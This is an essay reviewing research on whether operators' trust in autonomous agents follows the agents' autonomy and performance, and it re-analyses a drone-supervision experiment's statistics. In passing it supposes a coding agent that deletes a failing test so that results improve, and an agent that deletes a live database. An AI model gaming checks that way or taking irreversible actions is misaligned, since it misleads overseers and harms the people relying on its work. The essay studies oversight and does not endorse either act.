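# Whether operators' trust in autonomous agents follows the agents' autonomy and performance

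## What it means for trust to follow autonomy and performance

An autonomous agent is a system that selects and carries out actions towards a goal without step-by-step instruction. A person usually supervises it and answers for the result. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, call this person the operator. Since the 1980s they have tried to find out what makes operators trust automated systems and how that trust affects operators' work. Two influences recur in this research. One is the level of autonomy, meaning how much of the deciding and acting the agent does before or without the operator. The other is performance, a term that covers several quantities.

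Much of the evidence comes from military simulations. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) describes one in which a single operator supervises four drones that search for soldiers along the possible routes of a supply convoy. One screen shows a map and a list of finds, and the other shows four live camera feeds. The drones fly themselves and photograph what they detect. Depending on the mission, the operator labels each find as friend, enemy or neutral, or the drones do part or all of the labelling. In a five-minute mission with 26 targets, the drones miss two and can mislabel two of the 24 they find. At the end, the operator picks a road for the convoy.

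Now suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent is a program in which a large language model reads files, edits them and runs commands. The software may ask for permission before each command or let the agent continue until the programmer interrupts. The programmer has other work open in another window. Most of the agent's edits are correct, but a few are wrong even though they pass every test.

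Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, split a supervisor's job into planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning from the outcome, and both people here do all five. A run of correct labels or clean edits should raise their trust, and a visible blunder should lower it. The effect of autonomy is harder to predict. The power to approve every action might raise trust, because it gives them a chance to stop each mistake. It might also lower trust, because they would find mistakes while reviewing the actions.

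### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give the standard definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's ..." when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A programmer who lets an agent work on a throwaway copy of the code has nothing to lose, so little trust is involved. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, call trust without possible bad consequences effectively meaningless. Laboratory studies have difficulty meeting this standard because their participants' decisions, such as which road a convoy should take, have no real consequences.

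Other authors define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the act of doing so. Lee and See instead distinguish four steps, in which beliefs about the agent shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. They use "trust" for the attitude and "reliance" for the behaviour, which may be delegating a task to the agent, following its advice or leaving its actions unchecked. Anyone who treats reliance as trust will attribute to trust the effects of workload, the operator's self-confidence or lack of time.

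Operators' reliance on an agent can differ from their trust in it. Suppose the drone operator catches one drone labelling an enemy as a friend, and from then on doubts everything that drone reports. When alerts arrive from the other three drones, she has no time to open the doubtful drone's next six labels, so she lets them all stand despite her doubts. The programmer may trust the agent with a one-line fix but type it himself because explaining it would take longer. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. Lee and Moray proposed in the 1990s that operators hand over a task when their trust in the machine exceeds their confidence in doing it themselves, so a nervous novice may rely on a mediocre agent.

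An agent's trustworthiness can differ from operators' perception of it. Lee and See sort the information behind that perception into performance (what the agent does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether that method suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it and whether the present use fits their intent). In theory, then, trust should depend on more than results. If the coding agent deletes a failing test, the test results improve, but a programmer who notices will probably trust the agent less. Lee and See also report that trust based on only one of these kinds of information tends to be fragile, which may explain why trust sometimes survives several faults and sometimes collapses after one.

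An operator's trust is deserved, or calibrated, when it matches how reliable the agent is. Lee and See's examples of overtrust include the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Their examples of undertrust include paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost their benefits. Lee and See also describe two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how strongly trust changes when the agent's capability changes. An operator who trusts a 95% reliable drone about as much as a 60% reliable one has poor resolution. Specificity is whether an operator trusts the right parts of an agent at the right times, for example the drones' detection but not their labelling, or the coding agent on small edits but not on database migrations.

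### Three kinds of performance

"Performance" in this literature can mean the agent's reliability, the operator's success at catching the agent's errors, or team performance, which is what the two achieve together. The drone simulation measures all three. Reliability is about 92%, both for detection (24 of 26) and for labelling (22 of 24). Success at catching errors is the share of wrong labels that the operator corrects and of missed targets that she finds. Team performance is the share of all targets that the operator and drones correctly identify, with the choice of road as a second, cruder score. If the drones label and file everything without the operator's help, team performance is about 85% (22 of 26 targets). It rises to 100% if the operator catches every error.

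A small formula shows how the quantities connect when the agent makes a first decision on every item. Let *r* be the agent's reliability, *c* the share of its errors that the operator corrects, and *s* the share of its correct decisions that the operator wrongly overturns. Then

team performance = *r*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *r*)*c*.

When the agent is right 92% of the time (*r* = 0.92), an operator who catches half its errors and overturns no correct decisions raises the team's accuracy to 96%. If she also overturns one correct decision in ten, the team's accuracy falls to about 87%, which is worse than the agent alone. An operator can therefore improve a good agent's results only slightly but can worsen them a lot. This makes team performance a poor measure of trust. Kohn and colleagues accept it as a measure only under strict control, where the agent is always right and every departure from its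 advice lowers the score. When the agent makes errors, a team may score highly because the operator trusted it very little and checked everything.

### Workload

Workload is the demand that a task puts on the operator, and most studies measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. According to NASA's manual, people rate a task on six scales. Mental, physical and temporal demand concern the task. Effort, frustration and "own performance" concern how the person got on with it. Each scale is a line of 20 intervals, which the software converts to a number from 0 to 100. The person then goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the member of each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5, and the overall score is

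workload = (sum of weight × rating) / 15.

If time pressure wins all five of its comparisons, it makes up a third of the score.

Because the index includes the "own performance" scale, operators who think they did badly get a higher workload score for that reason alone. When a study finds that workload rises as performance falls, part of the link may therefore come from the questionnaire. The index also measures what people felt rather than how many alerts were waiting.

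### How researchers measure trust

Kohn and colleagues found thirty measures of trust in use, most of them questionnaires. The most cited, the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, has 12 items about topics such as reliability, integrity and deception, and later work found it biased towards positive answers. Researchers even more often use scales they make up for their own study, often with a single item such as "How much do you trust this system?" Rebensky and colleagues adapted an older scale, with answers from 1 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely").

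Different trust questionnaires do not necessarily measure the same attitude. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* that two well-known questionnaires measure different things. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared two validated questionnaires with a single question in a medical triage scenario and found all three equally sensitive to changes in trust. Both results can be true, because two measures may respond equally to an error and still record different attitudes. This makes it risky to compare trust scores across experiments.

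Trust questionnaires are also limited by when people answer them. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) warns that ratings given after a task may miss how trust changed during it, even though the items within each of its two questionnaires agreed closely (internal consistency of .89 and .95, where 1 is the maximum). Asking more often can disrupt the interaction, as *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) points out. For example, answering a 12-item form every minute would change a drone operator's job.

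Researchers can instead watch what people do. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, list the usual signs: following the machine's recommendations, handing it a task one could do by hand, leaving it alone even when it errs, overriding it, and the time an operator takes to respond to it. This behavior can be recorded continuously without interrupting anyone, but it is hard to interpret. Accepting advice quickly counts as a sign of trust, but so does reacting slowly to an alarm, on the theory that a trusting operator has stopped paying attention. Rebensky and colleagues treat every photograph that the operator takes by hand as a sign of distrust in the drones. This may be right, but an operator with time to spare can also take more photographs.

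Operators' stated trust often doesn't match their actual use of an agent. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) describes earlier studies in which the two differed, so clearly in one case that its researchers coined the name "trust reliance paradox". Kohn and colleagues advise measuring both. They also point out that the behaviours available to an operator change with the agent's autonomy level, which makes it harder to compare trust across levels. An operator can show distrust of an agent that only advises by ignoring a suggestion, but she has to take over from one that acts alone, which is a bigger decision and takes more effort. Fewer interventions at the higher level could mean more trust, or just that intervening takes more effort.

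### Four questions in one

"Does trust follow autonomy and performance?" is at least four questions:

1. Does trust differ between levels of autonomy when the agent's reliability is the same?
2. Do operators in better-performing teams trust the agent more?
3. Does an operator's trust change when the agent's performance changes over time?
4. Is trust calibrated, so that its level matches the agent's reliability?

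An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Three operators each supervise an agent through three missions of 100 decisions. In the first mission they have a consent right (the agent acts only after they approve), and in the other two they have a veto right (the agent acts unless they stop it). The agent gets 90 decisions right in each of the first two missions and 70 in the third. Trust here is the percentage of decisions the operator expects the agent to get right.

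| Operator | Trust: consent, 90% reliable | Trust: veto, 90% reliable | Trust: veto, 70% reliable | Errors caught, of 50 | Team performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 96 | 86 | 2 | 84% |
| B | 90 | 90 | 80 | 17 | 89% |
| C | 71 | 69 | 59 | 35 | 95% |

Autonomy makes no difference here, since average trust at 90% reliability is 85 under both consent and veto. Better teams trust the agent less, since C, the sceptic, catches most of the errors and gets the best result. Trust follows the agent's performance over time, because all three operators lower their rating by 10 points when the agent gets worse. But reliability fell by twice as much, so their ratings show a failure of resolution. Calibration varies by operator. A trusts too much throughout and C too little, while B is exactly right until the agent deteriorates and then 10 points too high. The group averages (85 against a true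 90, then 75 against 70) would make calibration look much better than it is.

A researcher with only the last column and the trust ratings could correctly report that trust and performance move in opposite directions. Another who followed the same operators from the second mission to the third could just as correctly report that they move together.

The invented ratings are also in the same units as reliability, unlike most real ones. If an operator answers "How much do you trust the agents?" with 7 out of 10 and the drones are right 92% of the time, we can't tell whether that trust is too high or too low, because no particular score corresponds to 92% reliability. Such ratings can show whether trust rose or fell, but to judge calibration, researchers have to ask operators how often they expect the agent to be right, or observe whether they check it in the places where it fails.

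## Levels of autonomy and the rights to consent and to veto

The consent and veto rights of those three operators are points on a longer scale from Sheridan and Verplank (1978). *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* studied how people control undersea vehicles and their manipulators from a distance, and distinguished ten levels at which a person and a computer can share a decision. Researchers still use these levels, and Rebensky and colleagues reprint them in their drone study. The right-hand column below adds what happens at each level if the operator does nothing.

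| Level | What the computer does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Gives the operator a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead when the time runs out |
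| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | The action has already happened and stands |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked | The action stands and the operator doesn't hear of it |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator if it decides to | The action stands and the operator may not hear of it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the operator | The action stands |

The biggest step is from level 5 to level 6, where the drone begins to act even if the operator doesn't respond. Suppose a radio call distracts her for half a minute, just as a drone finds a soldier and classifies him as an enemy. At level 4, the drone suggests the label and she has to enter it herself. At level 5, she only has to press a button to approve it. In both cases, the soldier is still unlabelled when she returns. At level 6, her time to veto has run out and the drone has entered the label. At level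 7, the drone entered the label immediately and then notified her. Level 7 guarantees only that she hears about the action, and whether she can reverse it depends on what the action was.

These silences are as unclear a sign of trust as the operator's other behaviour, since she may have chosen to stay silent or may just have been on the radio. An explicit approval is better evidence, though people can press a button without reading what it approves.

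### Vetoes before the action and corrections after it

Researchers who work on uncrewed aircraft usually call the right to consent "management by consent" (level 5). When the human has a limited time to reject the automation's solution, they call it "management by exception" (level 6). Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) see uses for both in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. Management by consent keeps the operator involved, but she has to approve every action, and with several aircraft she may get more requests than she can handle. Management by exception can improve operators' performance in scheduling tasks and suits emergencies such as shutting down a reactor that is close to critical, but they consider it dangerous in military command, where the situation is much less certain.

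Cummings and colleagues give the example of the US Army's Patriot missile system in the Iraq war, which engaged a target unless its operators vetoed the engagement within about 15 seconds. It shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. They attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's recommendation without checking whether it is correct. That is probably part of the explanation, but the displays were also confusing and often wrong, and the operators lacked training. The same crews might have approved the same shots if the system had required their consent. But the case does show that a right to veto helps little when operators can't find out in time whether to use it.

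An operator who corrects an action afterward faces no countdown and often has better evidence. A programmer can run an edited program and see whether it works, which is easier than judging the edit from a description. But correction works only if the action can be reversed. The programmer can restore an old version of a file, but she can't recall an email that a customer has read or recover a deleted database that nobody backed up. Some actions are reversible only for a while. The drone operator can fix a wrong label until the convoy sets off down the road she chose because of it.

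The word "veto" often hides this difference. Rebensky and colleagues compare manual, advice, consent and veto conditions that range from level 1 to level 7, which suggests that operators in their veto condition correct the agent after it acts. Their results may not hold for a missile with a 15-second countdown.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) deals with reversibility by rating an agent's "efficacy" separately from its autonomy. Efficacy combines how much the agent can change with where it acts. An agent with comprehensive control gets a 3 in a simulated environment, which people can often reset, and a 5 in a physical one, where changes may be permanent. A "mediated" environment, where the agent affects the world only through what humans do with its output, falls in between. Rating efficacy separately is useful, but the environment categories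 fit coding agents badly. An agent that deletes a company's live database touches no physical object and needs no human intermediary, yet the loss may be permanent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their matrix initial guidance and suggest reversibility as a possible further dimension. For consent and veto rights, reversibility would have to be rated for each action, since the same coding agent can edit a file and delete a database within a minute.

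### Separate levels for separate functions

An operator may want a machine to gather information by itself but not to act on it by itself. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore proposed setting the level of autonomy separately for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. According to Rebensky and colleagues, the three researchers suggested that high levels are acceptable for acquisition and analysis, but that designers should keep decision and action at lower levels where the risk is high.

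This shows a difference that a single number hides. Two coding agents might both need approval before they change a file. The first proposes a repair for a bug that the programmer found herself. The second searches the code, decides which of several oddities is the bug, and chooses a repair before asking for approval. Both are at level 5 for action, but to approve the second agent's repair without redoing its work, the programmer also has to trust its search and diagnosis.

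*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* provides some experimental support for treating the functions separately. In its experiment, the effects of automation depended on which part of the task the machine took over. Performance was significantly worse when people and the machine generated options jointly than when either did so alone, so more human involvement is not always better. When the machine selected among the options, operators had a lower workload and a better grasp of the situation, but performance improved only slightly.

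### Objections to levels, and the replies

Even after the single scale was split into four, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, called levels of autonomy "incomplete and insufficient" for designing complex human-machine teams, mainly because they leave out how team members depend on each other. The drone operator, for example, can only check a label if the drone sends a photograph from a useful angle, and "level 5" doesn't specify whether it sends one. Rebensky and colleagues cite the same article for the related point that guidance on choosing a level doesn't cover how to build that level into an interface.

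In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) repeats his earlier argument that designers need descriptions of how people respond to the various levels of autonomy before they can develop detailed frameworks from them. Jamieson and Skraaning largely agree. They think that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, so that the models' predictions don't match real-life observations. They want researchers to study the problems of real operating environments instead of constrained, artificial tasks. Much of the research on trust and autonomy uses such tasks.

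Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the approach, arguing that a tradeoff model can meet some of Kaber's concerns if researchers simplify it in some places and elaborate it in others. In this model, a higher degree of automation (a higher level, or automation of a later function such as action) improves routine performance but makes things worse when the automation fails. The model is mainly about performance, so even if it is right, we couldn't infer from it whether operators trust a level-7 agent more than a level-5 one.

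Shneiderman (2020) objects to the ten-level scale's single dimension, on which the computer gains autonomy as the human loses control. Shneiderman separates the two and wants designers to aim for high levels of both. A coding agent could combine them by doing a whole job unaided in a separate copy of the project, listing every change, and letting the programmer discard any of them with one click.

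I think the disagreement is smaller than it looks once we distinguish a single action from a whole system. The old scale is hard to avoid for a single action, because silence can't mean both yes and no, but Shneiderman's two dimensions make more sense for a whole system. For experiments on trust, Johnson and colleagues' objection matters most, because moving participants from consent to veto usually also changes what the screen looks like, how often they are interrupted, and when they see the agent's mistakes. Any of these changes could affect their trust.

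### Scales for AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have drawn up new autonomy scales for agents that run on language models. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and names each of its five levels after the user's role.

| Level and user's role | Who plans | What the user can approve, change or stop |
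|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | The agent acts only on request or after approval |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | The user can edit the plan and take over the agent's work |
| 3. Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4. Approver | The agent | The user supplies passwords, resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions |
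| 5. Observer | The agent | The user can read logs and press an emergency off-switch |

Their "operator" directs all the work, whereas an operator in human factors may do little more than watch. They illustrate the levels with a single request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1 the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. At level 4 the agent shows its plan without asking for comments, and stops only for things like a login, an access key or confirmation of the report's format. At level 5 it simply delivers the report.

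The approver level is near the top of this scale because the agent asks for approval of only a short list of actions and goes ahead with the rest. An agent that needs approval for every action, as the name might suggest, belongs near the bottom. In Sheridan and Verplank's terms, an agent at the approver level is at level 5 for the listed actions and at level 7 or higher for everything else. The approver's scale also has no level for a countdown with a veto.

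Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt their six levels, A.0 to A.5, from the scale for self-driving cars. At A.2 the human must stay engaged and ready to take control. At A.3 the agent does most tasks independently but needs human input for critical decisions, and at A.4 it needs oversight only outside certain circumstances. This scale also ranks an agent that asks permission for critical actions above one that a human must constantly be ready to stop, the reverse of the order on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. The newer scales measure how much of a person's attention the agent needs over a whole job, while Sheridan and Verplank's measures who has authority over a single decision. "Higher autonomy" may therefore mean something different in a study of AI agents than in a study of drones.

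Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before each step, or let a weak one run alone on simple tasks. This makes it possible to run experiments on trust that keep the agent the same and vary only the user's rights. Their proposed test of autonomy fits the idea less well, because it mostly measures capability. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds human involvement until the agent reaches a set score. An agent that reaches the score alone counts as level 5.

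Other researchers have used both scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' levels to rate agents' risk and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, reduce Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale to three experimental conditions: the agent always asks before sending a message, asks only when it detects sensitive information, or never asks. In the last condition, participants can watch but can't intervene, so the experiment doesn't include a right to veto. There are still no standard terms, and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that researchers don't even agree on what an agent is.

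### When consent leaves fewer errors, and when it doesn't

Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" by approvers. A small calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose an agent takes 24 actions and 2 of them are wrong. Under a consent right, the operator gets a request before each action, and *c* is the chance that her review catches an error. On average,

errors left under consent = 2(1 − *c*).

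Under correction after the fact, the agent completes all 24 actions. The operator then reviews a share *s* of them (a different *s* from the one in the team-performance formula) and has a chance *d* of catching an error when she reviews it. If she can undo whatever she catches,

errors left under correction = 2(1 − *s·d*).

Consent leaves fewer errors whenever *c* is greater than *s·d*. The values below are invented.

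| Operator | *c* | *s* | *d* | Errors left: consent | Errors left: correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Approves out of habit | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Approves out of habit and rarely looks back | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.84 |

If the operator reviews requests as carefully as finished work (*c* = *d*), consent can't do worse than veto, because *s* is never more than 1. Veto does better in the second row because she reads only a quarter of the requests. She catches 80% of the errors in those, which gives *c* = 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. She later reviews half of the finished actions properly, and so catches twice as many errors as she did by reviewing requests. In the third row she doesn't do this later review properly either, and consent is slightly better again.

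Cummings and colleagues describe such habitual approval in an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues, in which uncrewed combat aircraft proposed plans for operators to accept or reject. The proposals were usually correct, and the operators got used to accepting them. At higher levels of automation, more attacks hit things that were not targets. In the example above, 22 of the 24 requests should be approved, so a similar habit could easily form. It would be harder to detect, because the operator who reads everything approves 93% of requests on average and the habitual approver 98%. A high approval rate in a coding agent's logs is therefore weak evidence of carelessness.

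When some actions are irreversible, correction leaves 2(1 − *s·d·u*) errors, where *u* is the chance that the operator can still undo an error she has caught. In the second row, *u* = 0.5 gives 1.6 errors, the same as habitual approval. With *u* = 0, both errors remain however carefully she reviews, and even a consent right used carelessly leaves fewer. A veto before the action doesn't depend on *u*, but the operator can review only the actions she gets to before their countdowns end. If she gets to a quarter of them and catches 80% of the errors among those, 1.6 errors remain.

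The formulas assume that the operator picks finished actions for review at random. If failed tests or odd-looking results lead her to the incorrect actions, correction works better than the formula suggests, and if the errors look normal, it may work worse. The formulas also don't count correct actions that are never carried out. In a five-minute mission, 24 requests leave 12.5 seconds for each. An operator who gets through 18 of them leaves six actions undone under consent, and on average 5.5 of those would have been correct.

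The two rights also affect how reliable the agent appears. Under consent, the operator in the first row notices 1.6 errors on average, so the agent seems to be right 93% of the time, close to the true 92%. Under correction she notices only 0.8, and if she assumes that everything she didn't review was fine, the agent seems to be right 97% of the time. She might then report more trust in the same agent under the veto right, simply because she has seen fewer of its mistakes.

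## The drone experiment that compared four levels of autonomy

Operators might trust an agent more under a veto right than under a consent right if they see fewer of its mistakes when they correct it afterwards. The drone experiment by Rebensky and colleagues could have shown this, because every participant supervised equally reliable drones at four levels of autonomy. Rated trust did not differ significantly between the levels, but performance, stress and workload did. A behaviour that the researchers took as a sign of distrust may also have differed.

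### Four missions with equally reliable drones

Forty-nine people finished the experiment, and the researchers analysed data from 41 of them. Their average age was 24, and most were new to drones: 54% had no experience with them and another 29% had less than five hours. Each participant spent about ten minutes on slides and videos that explained the four levels, then did a three-minute practice mission. They then did four five-minute missions, one at each level, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers told everyone beforehand that the drones would be right about 90% of the time; the true figure was 92%. Different drones made the errors in each mission, so that none of the four would look worse than the rest.

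Suppose a drone called Maverick photographs an enemy soldier. In the manual condition, the photograph appears without a label in a list of urgent events, and the operator opens it, picks "enemy" from a menu and confirms. In the advice condition, she does the same but sees a message that Maverick "thinks" the soldier is an enemy. In the consent condition, the message is that Maverick "marked" him as an enemy, and "enemy" is already selected in the menu, so she only has to confirm or change it. In the veto condition, Maverick's label takes effect immediately and the event goes straight to a list of solved events, where she can open it and change the label but isn't prompted to.

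"Veto" here therefore meant correcting a label afterwards (level 7). A wrong label could do harm only when the operator chose the convoy's road at the end of the mission.

Comparing trust in the manual condition with trust in the other three is partly a comparison between two different jobs. Rebensky and colleagues place the manual condition at level 1, where the computer offers no help, but that level describes only the labelling. The drones still flew, searched and took photographs by themselves. After a manual mission, an operator could judge only that work, whereas after the other missions she could also judge the drones' labels.

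### Better scores under consent and veto

| Measure | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress (distress questionnaire) | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong road, of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated effectiveness, 1 to 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

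Participants identified significantly more targets under consent and veto than under manual and advice, with less stress and workload. Consent did not differ significantly from veto on any of these three measures, nor did manual from advice. (The degrees of freedom in these tests fit 38 participants rather than 41, so three probably had incomplete data.) Participants practiced only in the manual condition, which should have helped manual if anything, so lack of practice doesn't explain the result.

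The gain is small when counted in targets. If the percentages refer to all 26 targets in a mission, participants got 21.9 right under manual and 23.0 under veto. Without human input, the drones would have got 22 right. Participants who labelled every photograph themselves therefore did about as well as the drones alone, and those with a veto got one more target right.

The choice of road is even weaker evidence, because operators chose wrongly in only seven of 164 missions. Rebensky and colleagues read the results as a sign that advice and consent keep operators involved enough to make accurate battlefield decisions. The largest difference was between manual and advice. All four people who chose wrongly under manual chose correctly under advice, and nobody did the reverse. If the two conditions were equally good, all four would still go the same way one time in eight (p = 0.125). The number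 of people who chose wrongly differed by only one between consent and veto.

At the end of the study, participants rated how effective each condition had been. They rated advice significantly lower than manual and consent, and the other differences were not significant. One participant called consent "the perfect balance of teamwork between the operator and the agent". Several complained that advice left them to do all the labelling and also gave them a suggestion to consider. Opinions on veto were divided. Most participants said it helped them scan the camera feeds, but one said they "did not like the drone making the choices for me".

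### Which errors people left uncorrected

The more autonomy the drones had, the more of their wrong labels went uncorrected, and most went uncorrected under veto. Of the targets that the drones missed entirely, participants found more under advice and consent than under manual, and the fewest under veto. Rebensky and colleagues chart these differences but report no significance tests for them. Each mission had only two errors of each type, so a few lapses of attention could change the results.

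The article's discussion claims more than its results support. It says consent had the best results for correct targets, missed targets, corrected labels and choice of road. Consent did lead on correct targets, though by a very small margin. But if more wrong labels went uncorrected at each higher level of autonomy, participants corrected more of them under advice than under consent. The level at which nobody chose a wrong road was also advice, not consent.

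Participants caught more of the drones' errors under advice than under veto, but scored 3.5 percentage points lower. Copying every suggestion would have scored 84.6%, and participants averaged 85.0% even with the errors they caught. They must therefore have lost nearly as many correct labels as they repaired, either by rejecting good suggestions or by running out of time to enter them all. Their comments support both explanations, as some second-guessed themselves after seeing a wrong suggestion and others found the labelling slow.

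An event that the operator never opens keeps a label that is usually right under veto, but has no label under advice. Part of veto's advantage therefore comes from the operator doing nothing, and is weak evidence of how well people and drones worked together. The formula for team performance gives a rough estimate of the operators' contribution. If they never replaced a correct label with a wrong one, they corrected about 26% of the drones' four errors per mission under veto and about 29% under consent. The more correct labels they changed or left unconfirmed, the higher the true shares are.

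### Trust ratings and manual photographs

The trust questionnaire came from *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019), a study of automated cars. It covers six qualities: competence, predictability, dependability, responsibility, reliability and faith. Rebensky and colleagues changed "autonomous vehicle" to "autonomous agents" and extended the scale from seven points to ten to allow more variation in the ratings.

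Average trust differed little between the four levels of autonomy (F(3,120) = 1.34, p = 0.262). The F value compares how much average trust varies between the conditions with how much it would vary by chance, and it tends to be near 1 when the conditions make no difference. The p-value means that differences at least this large would turn up in about 26% of such experiments even if autonomy had no effect on trust. Trust was slightly higher under veto than under advice or consent, as one would expect if operators trust an agent more when they notice fewer of its errors, but the gap could easily have arisen by chance.

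The second measure was how many photographs participants took themselves because they believed a drone had missed someone. The researchers counted these photographs as signs of distrust, an idea they borrowed from driving simulators, where people who take the wheel before a possible collision show that they don't expect the car to avoid it. Participants took the most photographs at the advice level, followed by the consent level.

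However, operators could have reasons other than distrust for taking photographs. The drones missed two targets in every mission, and the researchers had said in advance that the drones would miss some. Even an operator whose trust was perfectly calibrated would therefore take photographs, because that was how to record a missed target. The same photograph could count as both good performance and distrust, which is probably why the advice and consent levels had both the most photographs and the most missed targets found.

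The other problem is that an operator with a queue of unlabelled events has no time to search four camera feeds, however little she trusts the drones. Rebensky and colleagues themselves explain the pattern by spare time. They say that manual kept people too busy to take photographs, that advice and consent freed some time, and that veto would have freed more if people hadn't become complacent. Their workload scores only partly support this explanation. Advice produced the most photographs, but its workload score was 60.8 against 61.2 for manual, so there is no sign that it freed any time. Veto had the lowest workload, so it should have produced the most photographs if spare time were the only influence.

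Several members of the same laboratory were later sceptical of this type of measure. In *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams*, Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022) rated ways of measuring trust on eight criteria. They gave "usage behaviours", such as overriding an agent or doing its task by hand, low marks on four criteria, including selectivity, which is how well a measure separates trust from factors such as stress or workload.

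### Checking the distrust result

Rebensky and colleagues first tested the ratings and the photographs together, and the result missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (F(6,35) = 2.24, p = 0.06). They acknowledge this, but add that a reader willing to accept 0.06 will see a noticeable effect on distrust. They then report a significant effect for the photographs alone (F(3,120) = 2.68, p = 0.039).

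The reported F value and p-value can't both be right. In a standard F table, an F of 2.68 with 3 and 120 degrees of freedom corresponds to a p-value of 0.050. The article also reports a partial eta squared (the share of variation that the conditions account for once differences between people are set aside) of 0.067. That effect size would require an F of about 2.87, which does give a p-value of about 0.039. The F value is therefore most likely a misprint, and the p-value may well be correct.

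Even so, a p-value of 0.039 is weak evidence. The joint test, which guards against chance findings when researchers look at several measures, wasn't significant. A simple correction for testing two measures would lower the threshold to 0.025, and the photograph result is above that. Given the doubts about what a photograph means as well, there is very little evidence that the level of autonomy changed distrust.

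### What 41 people could reveal

The lack of a significant difference in rated trust is also weak evidence that autonomy has no effect on trust. An experiment with 41 people, each tested at four levels, has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that accounts for about 8.5% of the variation. The observed effect on trust accounted for 3.3%. If the true effect were that large, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in three.

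When comparing just two levels, the smallest gap in trust the experiment could reliably detect is about 0.45 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much the gap varies from person to person. For example, some participants might trust the drones a point or two more under veto than under consent, and others a point or two less, giving a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The experiment could then reliably detect an average gap of about 0.7 points on the ten-point scale, but it would often miss a gap of half a point.

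Rebensky and colleagues tested only for a difference in trust between levels of autonomy, so they did not show that trust is the same at every level. To show that, they would have had to specify a gap too small to matter and then show that the data rule out anything larger. They are suitably cautious, concluding that trust may not be directly affected by the level of autonomy "in this particular setting".

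They also describe their result as consistent with earlier research, but the support for this is weaker. They cite Du and colleagues for finding no evidence that explanations raised trust in automated cars. That is correct for explanations in general, but trust ratings did differ between conditions (F(3,93) = 4.81, p = 0.008). Thirty-two people rode in a simulated car under four conditions: it gave no explanations, explained each action seven seconds beforehand, explained it just afterwards, or explained it and then asked for permission. They gave the highest trust ratings to the car that explained beforehand and then acted, and the difference from the car that asked permission was significant (p = 0.04). When they ranked the four cars by trust, these two did not differ significantly. The ratings came from almost the same questionnaire as in the drone experiment, and they showed a difference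 between acting and asking in a smaller sample.

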